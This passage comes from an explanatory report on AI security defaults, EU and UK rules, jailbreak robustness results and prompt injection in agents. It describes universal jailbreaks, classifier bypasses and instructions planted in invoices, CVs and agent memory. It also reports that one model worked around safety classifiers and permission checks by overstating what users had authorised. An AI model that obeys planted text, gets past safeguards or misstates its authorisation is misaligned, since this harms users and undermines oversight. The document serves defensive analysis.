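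The duty falls on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 15 applies to both hosted and installed systems, so it covers some of what the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. But it is limited to high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction, a tool built to score job applicants would be high-risk, and its provider would have to deal with the attack. A general drafting assistant would not be high-risk, even if it had access to the user's whole mailbox.

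Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

| Text | Model maker | Maker of the application or serving software | Deploying organisation | Force in December 2026 |
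|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Covered as a Developer | Covered as a Developer | Covered as a System Operator | Voluntary |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if the model is part of a product | Covered if it supplies the software commercially for users to run | Not covered for its own use | Reporting duties only |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Only if it also provides a high-risk system | Covered if the system is high-risk | Not bound by this article, unless changes to the system make it a provider | Not yet applicable |

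So none of these texts requires anyone today to ship an AI product with safe settings. From the end of 2027, the main obligation will fall on companies that sell software for customers to run themselves. This would help the invoice firm if it bought its model server, but not if it used a chat page in the browser, where it would still depend on the provider's choices about account security and filters.

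### Free and open-source software

Organisations that host their own models often download a free, open-source program, such as the model server Ollama or the agent OpenClaw, and run it with its default settings. The argument for safe defaults seems strongest in these cases, since no provider stands between the program and its user, but they are also where the law requires the least.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a publisher's duties depend on how it makes money. Orrick sets out how the Commission's guidance draws the lines:

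- An individual who publishes a free version is outside the Act, even if they also sell a paid one.
- A company with a free and a paid version has only the duties of an "open-source software steward" for the free one.
- Anyone who charges for the program itself is a manufacturer with the full set of duties. The same can be true of a publisher that uses a free program to make money from other products, or that requires users' personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility.

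Offering optional paid support or a donation link doesn't make a publisher a manufacturer. A website that only hosts the code for others is not responsible for it.

Article 24 of the Act gives stewards modest duties. They must have a documented policy on secure development and on handling vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. They also have some reporting duties. The secure-by-default clause doesn't apply to them, and the authorities cannot fine them. If an individual, a steward and a manufacturer each published the same program with the password check turned off, only the manufacturer would be breaking the law, even though the three programs would be equally easy to break into.

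The European Union did this because open code contributes to research and innovation, and people who give their work away might stop if publishing it exposed them to product regulation. The Act also requires a company that builds a free component into a product it sells to exercise due diligence over that component and meet the Act's requirements for the whole product. If a vendor sold an office appliance with a free model server inside, the vendor would be responsible for an unsafe default in that server.

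That works when there is a vendor, but a firm that downloads the server and runs it for its own staff puts nothing on the market, so no manufacturer takes over responsibility. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes to attest the security of open-source software, and users could start or finance an assessment. A volunteer project has no duty to take part, however.

The UK code and EN 304 223 cover open-source models, but say some Developer provisions are "less applicable" to them. They require a System Operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls. With free software, the deploying organisation therefore has to do the security work, and it may do it as badly as the agencies feared. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, so Article 15 will apply to free and paid CV-scoring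 tools alike.

### Objections

One objection is that safe defaults make products less useful. A team cannot share a model server that accepts connections only from its own machine, and an email assistant is useless without access to email. The loosening guide works well for the server, because the team reads a warning and then changes one setting. The Cyber Resilience Act also permits this. The European Commission accepts that manufacturers may let users weaken or remove protections, for example to work with older equipment, if they account for the risk and tell users how to deploy the product securely. The guide helps less with the assistant, because the customer wants the access that creates the risk.

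Compliance also costs makers money, and badly written rules can discourage security work. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worried that routine security fixes might trigger heavy obligations under the Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the final guidance reduced that risk.

Makers also cannot foresee every deployment, as defenders of added controls point out, but the Act requires manufacturers to consider only the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use, and holds them responsible only for the settings they deliver. The European Commission gives the example of a microcontroller, a small chip for running devices, that may have to ship with its network interfaces disabled. Another company can enable them for its own product, and the chip's maker isn't responsible for that change. A maker who can't tell whether a server will sit on a private network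 or the open internet does less harm by assuming the internet.

The best-supported objection is that users switch protections off. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show that experienced users often work without the default approval step. This contradicts the premise that people keep defaults, at least for a protection that interrupts them all day. Makers can reduce the interruptions, for instance by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The UK code's duty to consider the risks of each new setting could also reasonably extend to the option to turn approval off. But makers who keep that option should expect many people to use it. Users have much less reason to remove a password requirement or a restricted network address, because these need little attention once the software is working.

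## Which protections are on when an organisation starts using a hosted model

Until the EU's rules on secure defaults apply, providers of hosted models mostly decide which protections are on by default, and their choices differ more than a customer might expect.

An organisation usually reaches a hosted model through an API, which lets the organisation's programs send requests to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run an API for their own models. The cloud platforms Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud rent out models, often from several developers. One of the protections that vary most is the content filter, which blocks any text that scores above a set threshold.

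### Opposite defaults at Google and Microsoft

Google's Gemini API has five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, all five are off until the customer turns them on. Google's *Safety settings* gives "the model's inherent safety" as the reason. In other words, Google expects built-in refusals to be enough for most uses. Google also blocks a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, and customers can't turn this off.

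Google Cloud has also left its adjustable content filters off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the service returns no safety ratings when a filter is off. A customer who keeps the default therefore can't check later what the filter would have caught.

Google used to filter more by default. An older version of its documentation listed "Block some" as the default for every category, which blocks text with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. A later version kept that default for most models but listed "Block none" for newer stable ones. A firm that never set a filter could therefore have lost its protection by switching to a newer model. It would have had no warning, since the only visible effect is that the service blocks fewer requests.

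Microsoft, by contrast, applies a default filter to all models on Azure. It screens both prompts and answers, with the threshold set at medium severity for hate, violence and sexual content. If a text exceeds the threshold, the customer's program gets an error that names the category. The defaults also cover "user prompt injection attacks", which in practice means jailbreaks. An older Microsoft page, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, lists the detector for these direct attacks as on by default for user prompts. That detector offers little protection to a firm whose agent reads email, because the attack it has to fear comes from someone other than the user. Such a firm should check the setting for indirect attacks separately.

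One likely reason for the difference is that Azure offers models from many developers, and some of these models refuse much less than others. A uniform filter gives all of them a minimum level of protection. Google can set Gemini's defaults for one family of models. Whether Google is right to rely on built-in refusals depends on how well they hold up under attack.

Microsoft's choice also has a drawback, because Azure's default filters sometimes block legitimate requests. A customer complained about this on Microsoft's support forum in December 2025. Varshney (2025), a moderator working for Microsoft, confirmed that it happens, especially when a text contains personal information, and recommended creating a custom filter with different severity levels. The customer noticed the strict setting and learned how to loosen it, whereas a Gemini customer who would want a filter gets no similar sign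 that it is off.

The thresholds are hard to compare because two services could both be set to "medium" and block quite different texts. Azure's "medium" refers to how severe the content is, whereas the Gemini API's setting is based on how likely the content is to be unsafe. Google gives the example that a sentence about a robot punching someone might get a higher probability than one about a robot slashing someone, although many people would consider the second worse. Google Cloud's default method uses both probability and severity.

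### OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for all API features for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. It doesn't train its models on API data unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's moderation service, which scores content for harmfulness, has a separate endpoint from text generation, so developers generally have to request the scores.

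OpenAI can keep some data for longer than 30 days because certain features need it to work. The Responses API, a main way to generate text, stores each response for at least 30 days by default. Uploaded files and saved conversations stay until somebody deletes them, although a developer can give files an expiry date. A firm that uploaded contracts for a trial project could easily still have them on OpenAI's servers years later.

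Anthropic's API has safety classifiers, which are content filters that the customer can't adjust in the ordinary settings. *Refusals and fallback* lists them for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and several other models. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns the policy area to the customer's program. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those that its biology classifier stops before the model writes anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, presumably by making an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts pay for each one.

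According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days for most models, except when it needs to keep them to meet legal duties or enforce its usage policy. Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after responding. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, this arrangement does not cover the web console where developers try out prompts, or Claude Managed Agents unless the customer hosts them itself.

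Anthropic's classifiers still apply when a customer uses Claude through another company. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy. Amazon released its separate filtering product, Bedrock Guardrails, as a tool that customers set up themselves by creating a guardrail, choosing its filters and attaching it to requests. An application moved from Azure to Bedrock may therefore not have an equivalent filter by default.

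| Route | On at the first request | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse logs, up to 30 days | Using the moderation service; applying for zero data retention |
| Anthropic API | Safety classifiers on current models; deletion of most data within 30 days | Deciding what happens after a refusal; requesting zero data retention |
| Gemini API | Blocks on core harms | Turning on any of the five filters, including the one for jailbreaks |
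| Gemini on Google Cloud | No adjustable filter | Turning on filters and choosing thresholds |
| Azure | Filter at medium severity; jailbreak detector | Changing thresholds; checking the setting for indirect attacks |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's safety classifiers | Creating a guardrail |

These defaults do little against an instruction hidden in a document such as a supplier's invoice. Google tests and retrains detectors for planted instructions, but Gavish describes that work for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and the other office products, and a developer who calls the Gemini API may not get the same protection.

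### One model with two sets of safeguards

Much of what people call model safety is configuration, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show. Anthropic released them on 9 November 2026. Like the 5.1 versions, they are one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is less restricted.

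In most Claude applications, questions flagged by Fable's cybersecurity safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged by its biology safeguards go to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the model could otherwise help people build bioweapons or carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks. Mythos has the same weights as Fable, but it may answer the same question in full for a vetted researcher. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that when Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos models, it described the safeguards as a configuration applied while the model runs, separate from the weights.

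The extra safeguards seem to have little effect on performance in general scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a gap small enough to be noise. It gives only the Mythos scores for the cybersecurity and protein design tests, where the safeguards should matter most, so a buyer would be wrong to expect the same results from Fable.

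Anthropic can also change the safeguards after release. In August 2026 it cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless questions, but it continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Hosted customers get relaxations like this automatically, just as they get improvements. An organisation that tested Fable 5's biology safeguards in July would have had to retest them after the August change to know which protections it still had.

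Both products also share whatever refusals the model learned in training, so configuration doesn't explain everything. The outer layer depends partly on how the model inside it behaves. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic caught cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

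### The price of keeping no data

Customers with confidential data usually want the provider to store as little as possible, but stored prompts help the provider detect attacks that look harmless one request at a time. For example, an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work, is much easier to spot in a month of logs than in a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping prompts and answers from the company's most capable models for 30 days. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read them, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only in cases such as an automated flag for potential harm.

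The rule covers Fable 5.2 on every platform that offers it, including Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry. An organisation with zero data retention therefore had to give it up for Fable or keep using other models, unless Anthropic made an exception. Anthropic has made temporary exceptions for eligible customers. Classifiers still screen each request from these customers, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, so the customers keep the basic filter but lose the search for patterns across requests.

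OpenAI's customers need its approval for zero data retention, and once they have it, OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. A company that runs a public chatbot this way gains privacy but has to monitor its users itself. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI scans incoming images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review.

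Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer monitoring that doesn't give the provider a stored copy of the customer's data. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps prompts and responses in cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. Automated systems search that storage for signs of misuse. When they find something, they write a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team can collect it. The service was in public beta by late November 2026, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also requires customers to set up their own storage.

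This seems better than having to choose between privacy and monitoring, but it isn't on by default. The customer has to be eligible, set the storage and access rules, and pay for the space. If an organisation does nothing, the provider stores its prompts, unless the organisation already has zero data retention, in which case it goes without the wider search.

### From a chat page to downloaded weights

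A consumer chat product comes with the most protections already on. The user logs in, the provider has written the system prompt, and Claude's apps switch to another model by default when a Fable request is flagged. If users turn this setting off, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. The weak point is privacy, because zero data retention doesn't cover consumer plans. Users can delete a chat at any time, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows up to 30 days for its removal from the company's own systems.

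A developer who moves to the API keeps the provider's classifiers and logs but loses the rest of the finished application, including its system prompt, which made a measurable difference to how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. API customers also have to configure the switch to another model, which the application makes automatically. *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to a feature of its testing software, notes that Anthropic's automatic version of this switch works only on Anthropic's own API, not on the versions of Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer.

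When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a normal response with a refusal marker instead of an error. In the AWS example, the response contains no text. If the invoice firm's program checks only for errors, it could file an empty summary and report success.

The login also changes, because a program usually identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who obtains the key can use the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

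An organisation that runs a model from downloaded weights loses everything the provider ran: the classifiers, the logs, the search for patterns and the power to close an abuser's account. Only the built-in refusals remain, and anyone who holds the weights can train those away. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable and Mythos, the two products would no longer differ, because the organisation running them would decide which safeguards to add.

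| Protection | Consumer chat product | Developer interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone trains them away |
| Provider's filters | Whatever the provider has put in the product | Depends on the provider; adjustable ones may be off | None |
| Provider's system prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring for misuse | By the provider | By the provider, with less under some privacy arrangements | Only if the organisation does it |
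| Control of access | Personal login | Secret key | Whatever the organisation sets up |
| Where the text goes | To the provider | To the provider or cloud platform | Stays on the organisation's machines |

The size of these steps varies by provider. A developer using the Gemini API with all five filters off already lacks much of the protection an Azure customer still has, and so would lose less by downloading an open-weight model with equally good refusals. Besides improving confidentiality, downloading prevents the provider from loosening the model's behaviour overnight, although it also prevents the provider from repairing it that quickly.

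### What no provider supplies

Suppose a law firm connects a hosted model to its document store through a single account that can open every file. The firm advises two companies that are bidding for the same contract, and a lawyer on one team asks the assistant for the other client's prices. Azure's filter doesn't block the request, because it contains nothing violent or hateful. Anthropic's classifiers don't flag it, because it isn't a cyberattack. OpenAI logs the conversation, which breaks none of its rules. The assistant can then give the lawyer the other client's confidential prices, even though every supplied protection is working as intended.

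A provider's default settings can't stop a law firm's model from revealing prices in a file to a lawyer who isn't allowed to see it, because only the firm knows which lawyers may see which files. The model can't find out by asking the lawyer, because it can't verify the answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, so a lawyer who claimed permission might well get the prices.

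Connected services raise a similar problem. If a developer links OpenAI's models to an outside tool, the data sent to that tool falls under the tool owner's retention policy, whatever the customer has agreed with OpenAI. A firm approved for zero data retention can still connect a calendar or search service that keeps all the data it receives.

Providers also can't supply staff to respond to warnings. Anthropic's Safety Cases can flag an agent that has gone beyond what its user intended, such as by breaking into an internal database. Large companies can feed these cases into the alert systems their security staff already watch, but a firm with no security staff could pay for the storage every month without anyone reading the cases.

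## How well built-in refusals withstand deliberate attack

Google leaves Gemini's adjustable filters off because it trusts the model's built-in refusals. An organisation that downloads a model gets little from the developer to prevent misuse other than built-in refusals. Whether refusals are enough depends on how well they withstand deliberate attempts to get past them.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. AISI's experts posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The forbidden answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

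### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second required a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert work, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

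The 40-fold difference comes from only two systems, and the two attacks involved different kinds of work. Looking up a known weakness is quick on any system that has one. If someone had published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might have needed only minutes, though only until the provider blocked it. Once a jailbreak has been found, protection depends on how quickly the provider notices and responds. AISI also warns that it measured whether the systems complied, and that an answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

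AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Only the training becomes part of the model, so the seven-hour result is evidence about a provider's whole service, and an organisation shouldn't expect the same result from the model's refusals alone.

### Why only some models and topics improved

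Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on other recent systems. AISI found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. In data from a public competition in attacking agents, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

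Companies have concentrated this effort on a few topics. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker notes that such a model can look very robust in its system card, yet people quickly post toxic output from it on social media.

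The gain doesn't spread to other topics because a monitor for biological misuse doesn't catch fraud, for example. AISI also suggests that a topic is easier to defend if it has few harmless uses, because the provider can block more requests without hindering customers. That makes cybersecurity difficult to defend, since a company testing its own network asks many of the same questions as someone planning to break into it. Biology has this problem too, which is why Anthropic had to loosen Fable 5's biology blocks. Coverage can have gaps even within one topic, and AISI found that systems answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

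### Hosted models in 2026

As models became better at hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic put much more work into cybersecurity safeguards, but these can still be broken. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had given them. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns.

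OpenAI's later results suggest that the refusals themselves have improved. In describing its work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

Part of that drop may come from how OpenAI builds its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Automated attackers wrote them with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Astra could have done well only because its training included similar attacks. To check this, OpenAI kept one attacker out of Astra's training and had it write half of the prompts. OpenAI says Astra still refused at high rates.

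OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. To account for attackers who keep trying, Astra passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite unlike those in its training. Both tests left out the classifiers and other protections that OpenAI runs around the model, so they are unusually direct evidence about built-in refusals. Customers of the hosted service should be better protected than the scores suggest.

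Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for its most capable models. A dispute in June 2026 showed that it can be hard to tell whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Claude Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June, and soon afterwards an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Amazon researchers then found another way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the findings, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the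 controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic considers the Amazon finding minor. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it says the researchers only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the comparison with weaker models is a reasonable test of whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything new.

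The company distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and from universal ones. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a severity scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
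- how easily other people can find out about it

By these criteria, AISI's universal jailbreaks would score high on breadth, and an unpublished seven-hour attack would score low on the last criterion.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. As of 30 June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. That was encouraging but not strong evidence, because the public had had access to it for only about three days. Anthropic thinks that making a model completely immune to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

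### Open-weight models

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 because it ran the service, but a developer can't patch weights that people have already downloaded. AISI says that anyone with such a copy can remove the refusals cheaply, using basic techniques. Researchers have tried leaving harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns what it would otherwise have to refuse. AISI sees early evidence that this can work, but it's unclear how much precision developers can achieve.

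Some open-weight models are easy to jailbreak even with their refusals intact. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

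NIST's announcement is openly political, with the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A gap of 94% to 8% is too large for political spin to explain, but the test conditions could explain part of it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI probably accessed those models through their providers.

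A test suggests that DeepSeek's models are vulnerable on the company's own service too, not only when the weights are run without filters. In *Security Stress Test*, published by FAR.AI, testers attacked the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official API. Their three attack strategies required no advanced expertise and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

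American models have this weakness too. For *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco's security researchers tested eight open-weight models, including ones from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Cisco sells the testing product it used, so it stood to gain from finding problems, but OpenAI also treats attacks over several turns as a harder test. A model that resists single-message attacks well may therefore do much worse when an attack unfolds over a conversation.

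Newer Chinese models have improved in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI gave it 30 malicious cyber requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The best jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so a jailbreak can get past a refusal without producing a useful answer.

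But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks, in which an agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, the model never refused. Unlike the 30 requests, these tasks did not state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal more than to refuse the work a criminal would need. A sensible attacker would leave out the criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the US ones.

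This difference may help explain a report that seems to contradict CAISI's results. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint says that hackers in Russian-language forums are discussing how easy GLM-5.2 is to jailbreak for hacking. These hackers may be using better attacks than the 30 public ones, or giving the model the kind of task it never refused.

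The safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because it attacked only through prompts and did not remove the refusals. If a firm hosts its own model and worries about misuse by its employees or customers, the prompt results are still the more relevant ones, because those users can't retrain the weights through the firm's application. But someone could have removed the refusals before the firm downloaded its copy, so the firm should check that the copy comes from the original developer.

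### Why published rates don't line up

The 8.5% of requests that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse is barely comparable with the 8% that the US models answered in CAISI's DeepSeek study, so the similarity between the two figures is not good evidence that nothing has changed in a year.

| Test | What the testers attacked | Requests | How they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Two leading systems, safeguards on | Biological misuse | Experts worked until they found a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes; over 7 hours |
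| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's refusals | Cyber requests | The company's own jailbreak tests | Refused 91.5% |
| NIST | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Overtly malicious requests | A common jailbreaking technique | Answered 94% |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, no added filters | 30 malicious cyber requests | Best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| *Security Stress Test* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its official API | Several domains | Three attack strategies | Attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time |

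The choice of test requests alone can greatly change the measured success rate of attacks. Suppose attacks on a model succeed for 2% of biology requests and 60% of all others. The overall success rate will be 7.8% if 90% of the test requests are about biology, but 54.2% if only 10% are.

Attackers also differ in effort. Trying 30 jailbreaks and keeping the best one tests a model harder than trying only one, and adapting to each of the model's answers tests it harder still. Even a large set of published jailbreaks may be a weak test if the developer has trained the model against them. An attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

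Evaluators define a successful attack differently. In its GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI used AI graders to count answers that fully complied, and separately measured how much relevant detail they contained. OpenAI's multi-turn test scores whether an answer could meaningfully help someone do harm. AISI looks for attacks that preserve nearly all of the model's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the grader can turn a very high success rate into a very low one.

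What counts as a jailbreak can also change. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards restricted. Some of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 might therefore not count as a jailbreak of Fable 5.1. OpenAI can make Astra refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, so two people could get different refusal rates from the same model.

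Some testers attack a model alone, and others attack it with the provider's filters on. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and several Claude models with filters on, as the public gets them, but ran the Chinese models without adding any. This is a fair comparison for a firm choosing between a hosted US model and a Chinese one on its own server, because those are the protections it would get. It doesn't show which models have better built-in refusals, or how GLM-5.2 would do on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test.

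The most useful comparisons are therefore between models that one team tested in the same way at the same time. In such comparisons, GPT-6 Astra refuses more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.2 appears more robust than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. These results don't show whether Astra's refusals are better than Fable's. OpenAI warns against comparing its latest scores even with those in its earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing.

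### What a jailbreak means for an ordinary business

Most businesses worry more about data theft than about a chatbot explaining how to make a weapon. One view, close to Schulhoff's on plain chatbots, is that jailbreak results hardly matter to these businesses, because a jailbroken chatbot can't reveal a customer list it can't access. The tests mostly concern biology, violence and hacking, so they don't measure whether a model will show one client's files to another. A perfect refusal score would not have stopped the law firm's assistant from revealing a client's prices. At a firm where five trusted employees use a model to summarise invoices, a poor score might do no harm.

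Jailbreaks also matter because criminals use these models. In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a firm with decent monitoring would be a harder target, but many small firms have no monitoring.

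Choosing a model with stronger refusals does not protect a firm from these attackers, who will use whichever model helps them. The firm benefits a little from strong safeguards on the leading hosted models, because they delay the spread of dangerous abilities, though perhaps not for long. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities in June 2026 were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If that gap is typical, a firm has about four months to fix the weaknesses that a leading model can exploit before anyone can download a model that can exploit them too.

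Jailbreaks can also disrupt businesses that play no part in them. Firms that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it for nearly three weeks in June because of what Amazon's researchers had found. When the model returned, it was more likely to block ordinary coding work. A firm that depends on one of the most capable models should probably have another model ready.

For data theft, then, the first answer is mostly right about which product to buy, while the second is a reason to improve a firm's general security whichever model it uses. However, the models that resist jailbreaks better in these tests often resist planted instructions better too. DeepSeek's models did badly at both in 2025, GLM-5.2 did better at both than other Chinese models, and GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor at both. This could be because some developers work harder on security, as AISI's findings suggest.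 A very poor jailbreak result may therefore be a reason to look more closely at a supplier, but a firm whose agent reads email should look for tests of planted instructions instead of guessing from jailbreak rates.

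## Whether AI agents obey instructions hidden in what they read

AI agents sometimes obey instructions hidden in the emails, web pages and files they read. The best current models do so much less often than the models of a year ago, but attack success rates in tests from 2026 still range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the task, the attacker's skill and the safeguards around the model.

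### How a planted instruction becomes an action

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices that arrived this week. The program that runs the agent combines the developer's system prompt, a list of the available tools and the user's request into one text, which the model continues. To read the mailbox, the model writes a tool call, which is a short piece of text in an agreed format. The program recognises the format, fetches the emails and adds them to the end of the text. The model then continues from there, and the cycle repeats until the model writes its final answer.

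Anyone who emails the user an invoice can write part of the text that the model continues. The program marks where each part came from, but attackers can imitate the markers because they are also text, as Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey of such attacks. They also warn that an agent with long-term memory may save a planted instruction and act on it in a later task, after the original web page has disappeared.

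Developers train models to give the system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's request and then retrieved text. Training makes a model more likely to apply this ranking, but the model has no separate component that checks who wrote an instruction. The ranking is also hard to learn because users often want an agent to act on what it reads, as when they ask it to "follow the steps in this manual" or "deal with the requests in my inbox". A model that ignored every instruction in a document would be of little use for these tasks.

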